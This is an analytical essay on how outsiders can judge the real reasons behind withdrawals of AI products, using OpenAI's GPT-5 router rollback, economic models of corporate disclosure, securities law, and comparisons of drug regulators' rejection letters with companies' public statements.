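# How outsiders can tell why an AI product was withdrawn or rolled back

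## What counts as a withdrawal, and as its real reason

AI companies often remove products, models and features that people are still using. Any such removal is a withdrawal, whether temporary or permanent. The company usually gives a reason, often a commercial one such as low usage, high costs or a wish to simplify the product. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would remove two models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Its public log of changes, *ChatGPT release notes*, gives the reason as "limited usage". An outsider without access to OpenAI's internal records might also want to know whether either model had been harming people.

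Nothing in the log suggests that they had. But "limited usage" can be true without settling why the models were withdrawn. OpenAI had partly caused the low use itself, since by then only paying customers could reach either model, and only through a settings menu.

### Kinds of withdrawal

Withdrawals differ in how long they last, whom they affect and what replaces the product.

- A rollback restores an earlier version of the same product. In February 2026 OpenAI reset one of GPT-5.2's settings for how long the model thinks, having lowered it by accident in January.
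- A retirement is planned and permanent. OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before the date on which GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT.
- A temporary pause ends with the feature's return. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024 and began to restore the function that August.
- A restriction takes the product away from some users or some countries. In August 2025 OpenAI limited GPT-4.5 to subscribers on its Pro plan, "due to GPUs", the processors that run the models.
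- A cancellation comes before release. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called off the separate launch of o3, then changed his mind in April.

A cancellation is not strictly a withdrawal, because users never had the product. The question about reasons is the same, but there is less evidence to answer it, because there are no users to complain and no outsiders have tested the product. The other kinds overlap. A pause that never ends becomes a retirement, and one model can go through several kinds in turn, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did. Regulators define recall and withdrawal more narrowly, and their definitions vary by sector.

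### Actual reasons

The stated reason is whatever the company gives in public. An actual reason is a consideration without which the decision, its scope or its timing would have been different. If removing one consideration and changing nothing else would still have led the company to withdraw the same thing from the same people on the same day, that consideration was not an actual reason, even if the company repeatedly cited it.

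Suppose a feature earns a company $10 a month. It costs $6 to run, complaints about it cost $3 to handle, and the company's lawyers expect lawsuits to cost $2. The company drops the feature because the costs total $11. If any one of these costs disappeared, the feature would make money and the company would keep it. All three are therefore real reasons for the withdrawal, although none would have been enough alone. A company that cites only running costs is giving a true but incomplete explanation. Since there is no single real reason, an outsider can more usefully ask whether harm was among the reasons.

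Now suppose the running costs are 12. The company would drop the feature even without the complaints, but the complaints may have brought the decision forward by a year, or made the company pull the feature everywhere instead of in one country, as it had planned. This is why the definition includes scope and timing. If the expected cost of lawsuits is also 12, taking away either pressure changes nothing, which philosophers call overdetermination. The test then wrongly counts neither as a reason. One repair is to take both away together and count both if the feature then survives. Exact ties are probably rare, because two independent pressures would seldom lead to the same scope on the same day.

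Harm can be a real reason for a withdrawal even if nobody at the company had it in mind. Users who get bad advice from a chatbot may leave, and the product team then drops the product for low use. The team is sincere about its reason, but harm was also a reason, since those users would have stayed without the bad advice. Harm also raises legal costs and damages brands. In such cases, "safety" and "commercial" reasons are earlier and later stages of one causal chain.

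In July 2026, Meta launched a tool that let people generate images using public Instagram accounts, then dropped it the same week after widespread criticism over privacy, some of it from a Hollywood union, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Stan's *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (2026) discusses Meta's tool alongside an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted one day. Meta may have been protecting the people in the pictures or its own reputation. Either way, the risk of harm was an actual reason for the withdrawal, because there would have been no outcry without the privacy problem.

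A stated reason can also be true but leave out the specific problem. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped ChatGPT's "Nerdy" writing style "to simplify options and improve response quality". OpenAI later linked that style to its models' odd tendency to bring up goblins and gremlins, and the technology site Gizmodo reported the removal as one of the steps against it. The tendency was harmless, so this was not a safety withdrawal. "Improve response quality" loosely covers the problem, but no reader in March could have guessed it from those words.

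### The GPT-5 router: a safety effect without a known safety cause

A withdrawal has a safety-relevant cause if an actual reason for it concerns harm, or risk of harm, from how the system behaves or how people use it. It has a safety-relevant effect if it changes people's safety, whatever the reasons for it. A withdrawal can have such an effect without such a cause, as when a company switches off a protective feature purely to save money. OpenAI's removal of the GPT-5 router is a good example for distinguishing the two, which are easy to confuse.

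OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signs of good and bad choices, such as users switching models manually.

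In September OpenAI gave the router a second purpose. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and worked message by message.

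On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router, which switched between models automatically, for users on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. These users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the new fast model, unless they chose the reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, from a menu. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. The change was both a rollback to choosing by hand and a restriction by plan. It was perhaps also a pause, since OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. Even the earlier state is uncertain, because outsiders could not rule out hidden routing in GPT-4, as Fortune (2025) noted when GPT-5 launched.

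There are several published explanations for OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-5 router. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that it made the change "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays WIRED's reporting, also cites a source familiar with the situation, who said that the router had hurt daily user numbers because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. Cost is another possible reason. Reasoning models cost more to run, and Altman had said shortly after the launch that the router raised their use from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money, but this is an inference from the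 product, not from any internal figure.

"Choice" does badly on the counterfactual test. OpenAI wrote that free users could "still" select reasoning by hand, so the change only removed the automatic option. In March 2026 OpenAI gave paying users a setting that turns automatic switching on or off, and a company that mainly wanted to maximize choice could have offered free users the same. Lost daily users and cost both do better on the test, and both were probably actual reasons. Cost most directly explains why the change affected free users, since their long reasoning queries bring in no subscription fee, but impatience among free users could produce the same pattern. The evidence for lost daily users as a reason is one anonymous source, and nobody has published the size of either effect. Cost explanations also call for caution. The Decoder reported that some users had suspected OpenAI in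 August of using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models, but Altman's figures fit that suspicion poorly.

OpenAI also said that users in distress no longer needed the router because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. This defends the withdrawal but isn't necessarily a reason for it. It could explain the timing if OpenAI had been waiting for a fast model that was good enough, but the release notes are evidence against that. On 3 October, OpenAI had already declared an updated GPT-5 Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking in conversations with distressed users, and had begun routing those conversations to Instant unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. Reporters missed this step in December and presented the loss of distress routing as new.

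The October decision had some support in the test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the share of replies to deliberately hard conversations that stayed within the company's safety rules. On mental health (signs of psychosis, mania or delusion) the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.251, GPT-5 Thinking 0.466 and the October Instant 0.944. On self-harm the reasoning model kept a small lead. For December the relevant scores are in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

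| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 0.995 | 0.684 | 0.915 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.938 | 0.785 | 0.955 |
| Self-harm | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.963 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 0.476 | 0.640 | 0.633 |

The new fast model scores as well as or better than the previous reasoning model on all three kinds of distress. Compared with the reasoning model released the same day, it scores higher on mental health and slightly lower on the other two. Gaps of two or three points mean little, since OpenAI warns that the scores vary between runs. The gap is much larger on HealthBench, which grades answers to 5,000 health conversations. A free user who asks a difficult medical question without opening the menu now always gets the weaker model.

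Small differences in rates can matter at ChatGPT's scale. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 700 million weekly users, so that is over a million people a week across all plans. The rollback therefore affected safety, probably improving it for some users and worsening it for others. Nothing public indicates that harm from the router was a reason for removing it.

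### What a wrong answer costs

Users need to know why a product was withdrawn so they can decide whether to recheck what it told them. If a maker drops a chatbot feature because it gave faulty medical advice but cites "low use", people who acted on that advice have no reason to check it again, and they may move to a rival product with the same fault. Wrongly attributing a withdrawal to a fault usually does less harm, though it does lead people to give up tools that were helping them.

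Other developers copy designs, and what they build depends partly on why they think a product was withdrawn. A developer who thinks free users abandoned the router because it was slow will build a faster one, but one who thinks it endangered people in distress may give up routing and lose a way to pass hard conversations to a better model. The most worrying mistake is to take a harmful feature's removal for a business decision, because the developer may then build the feature again.

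If regulators miss a safety-relevant cause, nobody investigates and similar products stay on the market. Wrongly attributing a withdrawal to safety wastes investigators' time. If companies come to expect an inquiry after every withdrawal, they also have a motive to keep running products they have doubts about.

Researchers estimating how often AI products cause harm have to classify hundreds of withdrawals. Their estimates will be too low if they accept every commercial explanation, and too high if they attribute every withdrawal to harm. Either error is hard to notice afterwards because the records that could correct it are internal to the companies.

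## Why companies state one reason and not another

A company that withdraws a product can usually choose among several true reasons to give. If harm was one of them, the company has strong motives to leave it out. Injured users can quote an admission in court. Regulators may open an inquiry, and an admission helps them establish when the company knew. Investors will add the likely cost of both to their estimates. Users who liked the product may dispute that it hurt anyone. An admission about one model also raises questions about the others still on sale, since a company often builds its models with similar data and methods. Citing low usage avoids these problems, and users can hardly dispute the company's own usage figures.

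Companies also have reasons to be candid. If a former employee or a court document contradicts a company's account, people will doubt its next explanation as well. Some laws require companies to report harm to a regulator, whatever they tell the public. An honest company will also cite low usage when that was the reason, so a motive to hide the real reason is weak evidence that a company did so.

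Economists have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which a firm either publishes a fact or says nothing, and outsiders must interpret its silence.

### When silence gives the bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie. A seller with three apples would do better to write "at least three" than nothing, so buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

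The same argument applies to product safety. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and only firms above 0.9 publish their test results. The firms that don't publish then average 0.45, so every firm between 0.45 and 0.9 would look better if it published. Once those firms publish, the average for the remaining firms drops to 0.225, which gives the next group a reason to publish, and so on down to the worst firm. Economists call this unravelling. Smith works through the same steps in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, using the example of students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

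Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer does best to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then does best to disclose everything.

This result holds only if disclosure is free, outsiders can verify it, and they know that the firm has the information. If it held for AI products, nobody would need to investigate a withdrawal, because a company with a clean safety record would publish it and the public could assume the worst about the rest. Smith calls the result "non-descriptive", and later economists tried to explain why real firms stay silent so often.

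### Costs and ignorance

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 answer was that disclosure has a cost, such as the work of verifying a result or the harm done when competitors learn from it. In Smith's simplified version, a firm publishes only if its result, minus the cost c, exceeds what outsiders would assume from silence. On the 0-to-1 safety scale, if firms below a threshold T stay silent, outsiders assume a silent firm's result is T/2. A firm at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps every firm below 0.2 silent, and a cost of 0.2 keeps every firm below 0.4 silent.

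Smith notes that critics often fault this model for treating the cost as the same for every firm. For an AI company, the cost of publishing probably rises with the harm, because bad results lead to lawsuits and inquiries. Other costs are unrelated to harm. Smith cites research showing that firms often black out parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. An AI company might likewise withhold usage figures because they would help a rival.

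Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information that their firm could release without hurting its earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether the managers have any such information. A firm with nothing to report cannot prove it, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report. Milgrom had earlier assumed that a buyer could in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing that assumption but did not pursue it.

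In the model, v is the safety of a firm's product and p is the chance that the firm knows v. Every firm wants outsiders to think its product is as safe as possible. A firm that knows v publishes it only if v is at least some threshold t.

1. Two groups stay silent. Firms that know nothing make up a share 1 − p of all firms, and their products have an average safety of 1/2. Firms that know their v is below t make up a share p·t, with an average of t/2.
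2. Outsiders cannot separate the groups, so they judge any silent firm by the average of both: [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t].
3. A firm exactly at the threshold must gain nothing by switching, so this average must equal t. If it were higher, that firm would keep quiet. If it were lower, firms just below t would publish.
4. Setting the average equal to t and multiplying out gives p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

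For p = 0.5 the equation reduces to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so the threshold t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For p = 0.9 it is about 0.24. The solution also implies that the share of firms that stay silent is √(1 − p) and the chance that a silent firm is hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the firm knows (p) | Threshold, and average safety of silent firms (t) | Firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
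| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

So silence is stronger evidence of a bad result when a company tests heavily. At p = 0.5, most silent firms don't know how their product performs, and an outsider should lower their estimate only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.41. At p = 0.9, about two in three silent firms are withholding a result. The estimate should then fall to 0.24, still well above the zero that unravelling would imply, and some of the hidden results are mediocre rather than alarming. Heavy testers also withhold a narrower range of results in this model. A firm with a product at 0.3 would publish if p were 0.9 but stay silent if p were 0.5.

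The relevant p is the chance that the company knows about the particular harm. OpenAI has published scores for self-harm and emotional reliance, so p is close to 1 for those harms in the models it has scored. At the same company, p could be low for a harm that nobody had thought to measure. An outsider can therefore learn a lot from what a company tested, even without seeing the results. According to *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999), which extends this kind of model, the disclosure threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. Publicity about a company's tests should therefore make it more likely to release the results.

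Disclosures by other firms may have a similar effect. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. When one bank has evidently examined its loans, outsiders will assume that the others have too. If one AI developer withdrew a feature and named a fault, rivals with a similar feature would find it harder to appear unaware of whether theirs had the same fault.

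These models probably overstate how much managers conceal. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often they do. Managers in the models care only about the short-term share price, whereas real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit for speaking too late.

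### A reason is harder to check than a test result

In all these models, the firm either publishes a true fact or says nothing. A company that withdraws a product usually gives a reason instead, which is a claim about its own deliberations that outsiders can't check directly. Grossman excludes such claims from his argument. His example is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can verify, partly because "best" is so vague.

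Suppose harm contributed to 20% of withdrawals, but every company says "low usage" whatever the reason. An outsider then learns nothing from the statement, and the chance that harm contributed to any given withdrawal is still 20%. The reasoning that showed the seller's box was empty fails here, because companies with nothing to hide can't say anything that the others couldn't also say.

Outsiders could verify part of some stated reasons. For example, a company that cites low usage could publish the figures or let an auditor confirm them. If it could do so easily and doesn't, some scepticism is fair, since a company knows how many people use its product. But the figures would show only that usage was low. To rule out harm as a further reason, the company would have to prove that it had left nothing out, a claim that real outsiders, unlike the buyer in Milgrom's model, cannot check.

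A variant of Milgrom's model fits product announcements better. In this variant, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, a release note often has room for only one reason. If low usage, high costs and user complaints all contributed to a withdrawal, the company can give the most flattering reason without lying. A reader should therefore assume that the stated reason is probably true and is the one the company preferred to give.

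When a statement alone is not credible, a company can back it with an action that would hurt the company if the statement were false. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, acknowledges that many studies treat managers' announcements as not credible without such backing. Grossman's version is the warranty. A lawyer who cannot prove his skill can offer to charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses, terms that a bad lawyer would not want to match. Similarly, a company that says a retired model was harmless could let outside researchers keep testing it. A company that expected them to find a problem would risk more by making that offer, so the offer would be better evidence than the release note alone.

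### What crisis advisers recommend

Companies also get professional advice on what to say. Much of it draws on situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed to help organisations protect their reputations. The theory sorts responses into three groups: denying (rejecting any link to the problem, attacking the accuser or blaming someone else), diminishing (offering excuses or playing down the damage) and rebuilding (apologising and compensating).

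The right choice under the theory depends on how much responsibility the public assigns to the company. People blame a company little for tampering by outsiders, somewhat more for a technical fault, and heavily for human error or misconduct. They blame it more if it has had similar crises before. Apologies and compensation cost the most, and in experiments a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern for the victims. Apologising too readily can also make people think the problem was worse than they had supposed. A company that follows this advice will therefore accept about as much responsibility as the public already assigns to it.

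Before the public notices any harm, a company has no blame to answer, so a commercial reason is the natural one to give for withdrawing a product. After press coverage of the harm, the same company has reason to offer an excuse or an apology, even if its internal records are the same. When a company changes its explanation, it may therefore be responding to new pressure rather than new facts.

Denying responsibility outright is riskier than citing low usage. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, argue that researchers who judge denial should consider what happens if the organisation is later shown to be responsible. Emerald Publishing's *Crisis communication*, an interview with Coombs about the study, says that in most situations denying responsibility only adds to the damage. A company that cites low usage denies nothing,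 so it has no false statement to retract if the harm comes out later.

Under the theory, a company's duty to tell people how to protect themselves comes before its reputation. A company that gives a purely commercial explanation can fail in that duty.

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from experiments on how people react to statements. These experiments support predictions about what a well-advised company would say, but they don't show how often companies say it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on the theory to sort reported responses to AI failures, and includes a category for avoidance and denial.

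### Silence and half-truths in US securities law

American securities law treats silence differently from half-truths. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

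Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule also forbids omitting material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading investors. Moab argued that Macquarie had a duty to disclose the cap under Item 303, a regulation that requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their income. The justices unanimously held that an investor suing over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify something the company said that the omission made misleading, even if the omission breached Item 303.

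The Court called the first kind of case a pure omission, meaning silence in circumstances that "do not give any particular meaning to that silence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). By Dye's reasoning, a heavy tester's silence always means something, but a court may well want more evidence than an economic model. A half-truth, by contrast, is a statement that is true as far as it goes but omits critical qualifying information.

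A company that withdraws a model without giving a reason has made a pure omission, while one that cites "limited usage" when harm was also a reason has come closer to a half-truth. The rule therefore gives lawyers grounds to prefer a vague explanation, or none, because investors can challenge a specific one.

The rule is narrow, however. It protects people who trade securities, so a user who acted on a chatbot's bad advice cannot sue under it. The omitted fact must also matter to investors, and the retirement of one model among many often doesn't. Private companies are subject to the rule when they sell shares, but outsiders seldom see what the buyers were told. Item 303 covers periodic filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which most private companies do not make.

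Companies that file with the SEC have less freedom to stay silent. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 without showing that any statement was misleading. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also creates liability for leaving a required material fact out of a registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares to the public. A company may therefore have to disclose a risk to investors in that document, even if it never mentioned the risk to users when it withdrew the product.

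## What drug records show about company explanations

Outsiders can seldom check a company's explanation for a withdrawal against a fuller account. Medicines are the best available exception. A company must send its trial data to a regulator before selling a drug, and the regulator writes down its objections. If the drug fails, the company usually gives its investors some explanation. Several research groups have compared the two accounts.

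Most of their comparisons concern drugs that had not yet reached patients, so the cases are closer to cancellations than to withdrawals. A regulator's objections are by definition its reasons for rejecting a drug, but if a company pulls its own application during the review, those objections are only evidence of the company's reasons, though often strong evidence.

### Rejection letters and press releases

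When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects a drug, it lists the reasons in a complete response letter. For many years the agency kept letters about unapproved drugs confidential, so each company could decide how much to tell the public. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared 61 of these letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases. Several of the researchers had access to the letters because they worked at the FDA.

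Researchers split each FDA letter and each company press release into separate statements, sorted the statements by subject, and checked which of the FDA's points also appeared in the company's release.

| In the FDA's letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
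| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18%), and another 13 releases matched nothing in the letter, so press releases gave none of the FDA's reasons for 24 drugs. The missing releases explain only a little of the overall gap. If the 11 unannounced letters were of average length, the companies that did announce a rejection still gave only about one in six of the FDA's reasons. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) points out that no company published the letter itself.

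Karst and Torrente, two lawyers who write about the FDA, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) that the study did not show how many of the 687 reasons were important. They also suspected the researchers of building a case for the FDA's long campaign to publish the letters. Outsiders could also check securities filings, which gave more detail than the press release for 7 of the 33 letters that companies mentioned in both.

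The point about importance is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, since the average letter contained 11 statements, some presumably minor, and nobody expects a press release to list them all. But it does not apply to a call for a new trial or to extra deaths. Companies mentioned the new trial in most cases, perhaps because investors would soon notice the delay and the cost. They mentioned the deaths in only one of seven cases. That is a small sample, and some of the differences in death rates may have been due to chance, but patients would most want to know about this kind of finding.

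Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to review an application. The agency first checks whether an application is complete enough to review, and sends a refuse-to-file letter if it isn't. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 of these letters, for applications submitted from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of them. Of the 644 reasons for refusal given across all 103 letters, companies disclosed 35 (5%), including 11 of the 196 that concerned safety or efficacy. These figures overstate how much companies revealed, because the researchers counted a partial mention as disclosure.

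Most of the gap in this study comes from companies saying nothing about the letters they received. If the 16 disclosed letters were of average length, they contained about 100 reasons, and the companies mentioned roughly a third of those.

Disclosure also varied with a company's ownership and size. Companies with shares trading in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. Private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and that company was preparing to list its shares. Part of the difference may come from the search, since private companies don't file the reports in which the researchers looked. But we would also expect this difference if companies disclose mainly to protect themselves from investors. Companies with more than 1,250 employees disclosed 2 of 235 reasons, against 33 of 408 for smaller ones. A large company can reasonably judge that investors won't care about a refused application,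 which can decide the future of a small one.

### After the FDA began publishing its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, all for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. It blacks out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The law firm Debevoise writes in its guide, *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), that these redactions mostly cover manufacturing details and leave the clinical objections largely readable.

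The FDA overstated the 2015 study when citing it to defend the new policy. The agency wrote that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, but Lurie and colleagues had measured omission, and a press release can leave out six reasons in seven without containing a false statement. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes a more careful description from Gabriela Lenarczyk, a University of Copenhagen researcher who has studied the letters. She said company statements "may be accurate but are, unsurprisingly, selective".

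The best-known contradiction so far involves Corcept Therapeutics and relacorilant, its drug for people who produce too much of the hormone cortisol. When the FDA rejected the drug at the end of December 2025, Corcept said that the agency wanted more evidence of effectiveness and that the company was "surprised and disappointed". About a month later, the FDA published its letter to Corcept. In it, the agency reminded the company that it had raised concerns about the clinical programme "on several occasions" before Corcept applied, according to BioSpace's *FDA Warned Corcept of ‘Significant Review Issues’ for Rejected Drug*. Corcept's shares fell more than 10% that day. A pension fund then sued, alleging that the company had oversold its application to investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corcept Investor Sues Over High Cortisol Drug’s FDA Rejection* (2026).

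Corcept correctly gave the main reason for the rejection but left out the history, which shows what the company knew and when. Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk* treats the letter as contradicting Corcept's claim of shock. That may be too strong, since managers can hear a warning, disagree with it and still be surprised. But investors who read only the announcement would not have guessed that the company had been warned.

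Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think companies say more about rejections now that the FDA may publish the rejection letter. Disc Medicine, for example, published its own letter when it announced its rejection in February 2026. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, shares the impression but had not seen a formal count. The policy could plausibly have this effect, since the law firm Debevoise advises companies to assume that the letter will come out and to write their announcements accordingly.

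Two things would complicate a before-and-after count. The FDA stopped publishing rejection letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy, and resumed on 10 July with 14 letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. Companies that received a letter in between could not know whether it would stay private. The letters themselves may also change, which would make company explanations from the two periods harder to compare. A regulatory consultant told BioSpace that he expects the FDA to write its letters differently now that outsiders will read them.

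According to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*, the petition's count included 127 published letters about unapproved drugs, and in at least 36 of them the application had not been public before. So for more than a quarter of these drugs, outsiders had not known there was anything to explain.

### Applications withdrawn in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published this kind of record for much longer. A company may withdraw an application at any time before the final decision, but it must give its reasons in a letter. The agency publishes the letter, a question-and-answer summary soon afterwards, and normally an assessment report within three months. Companies therefore write these letters knowing that readers will soon be able to compare them with the agency's view.

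*Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) examined all 330 drug applications that companies withdrew between 2006 and 2024. In 237 cases (71.8%) the company cited the agency's evaluation, and in another 10 it cited an evaluation it expected but the agency had not yet published. In 49 cases (14.9%) it cited marketing strategy. The agency's expert committee had taken an unfavourable view of 288 applications and a favourable view of 16, and had not finished reviewing another 25.

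Hitsch and Seifert report the companies' reasons and the committee's views as separate totals, which don't show how many of the 49 marketing explanations went with an unfavourable view. The minimum is 7. Only 330 − 288 = 42 applications lacked an unfavourable view, so even if marketing strategy was the reason given for all 42, the other 49 − 42 = 7 marketing explanations must have gone with an unfavourable view. The real number is probably well above 7, since it would be odd if every company without an unfavourable view had given the same reason. If marketing explanations were equally common whatever the committee thought, the number would be about 43, but that is probably too high because most of the companies with a favourable view withdrew for strategic or economic reasons.

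At most 247 companies cited an evaluation, published or expected, while 288 faced an unfavourable view from the committee. So at least 41 of those 288 (14%) gave another reason or none.

A marketing explanation may still be true. In *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026) examined in detail 31 applications withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. In 8 of them, the committee had objected to the wording that defines which patients may take the drug. A company can often meet that objection by accepting a narrower group of patients, but it may then decide that the smaller market makes the drug no longer worth selling. If it cites marketing strategy, it is giving the final reason for a decision that began with the committee's doubts.

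An unfavourable view doesn't prove that a drug harmed anyone. A company that hides such a view is more likely to be hiding a drug that didn't work than one that hurt people. Of the 1,040 objections and comments that Hitsch and Seifert coded, 348 were doubts about whether the drug worked and 141 were concerns about patient safety. Pennings and colleagues found major safety objections in 12 of their 31 cases and efficacy objections in 20.

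A company that withdraws early enough leaves little record. One of the 31 companies withdrew after only 62 days, before the committee had sent any questions. The reason given in press releases was commercial considerations after another company had bought it. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the agency published no assessment report for the drug.

Canada falls between the two systems. Companies there withdrew 14 submissions for new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. They withdrew 11 of these after the regulator, Health Canada, had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. Health Canada generally disclosed that deficiencies existed but gave few details.

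### Does publication make companies more candid?

| Study | Could outsiders soon read the regulator's view? | What the researchers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lurie and colleagues | Usually not | FDA reasons matched in press releases | 14% |
| Chahal and colleagues | Usually not | FDA reasons disclosed in releases or securities filings | 5% |
| Hitsch and Seifert | Yes | Companies that cited the agency's evaluation | 72% |

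Companies seem more candid when the regulator's assessment will become public, and the analysts' impressions of the FDA's new policy fit that. But the gap in the table exaggerates the difference. A European company counted as candid if it blamed the evaluation in general terms, even without mentioning the committee's specific objections, while an American company had to match the FDA's objections one by one. By the looser European standard, the American companies might have scored as high as 82%, because they issued press releases after 50 of the 61 letters.

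Another difference is that the European letters go to a regulator that already knows what it objected to, while American press releases go to investors who don't. A European company that withdraws has also chosen to stop, whereas an American company with a rejection letter often hopes to try again and has reason to keep promoting the product. Any of these differences could make the European letters more candid, even if publication had no effect.

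### Drugs already on the market

Removing a drug that patients are already taking is a closer match for withdrawing an AI product. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 prescription drugs removed from the US market since 1955, 88 by their manufacturers and 78 by the FDA. The split is approximate. For example, the paper lists the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) as an FDA ban, although its maker, Merck, withdrew it voluntarily in 2004.

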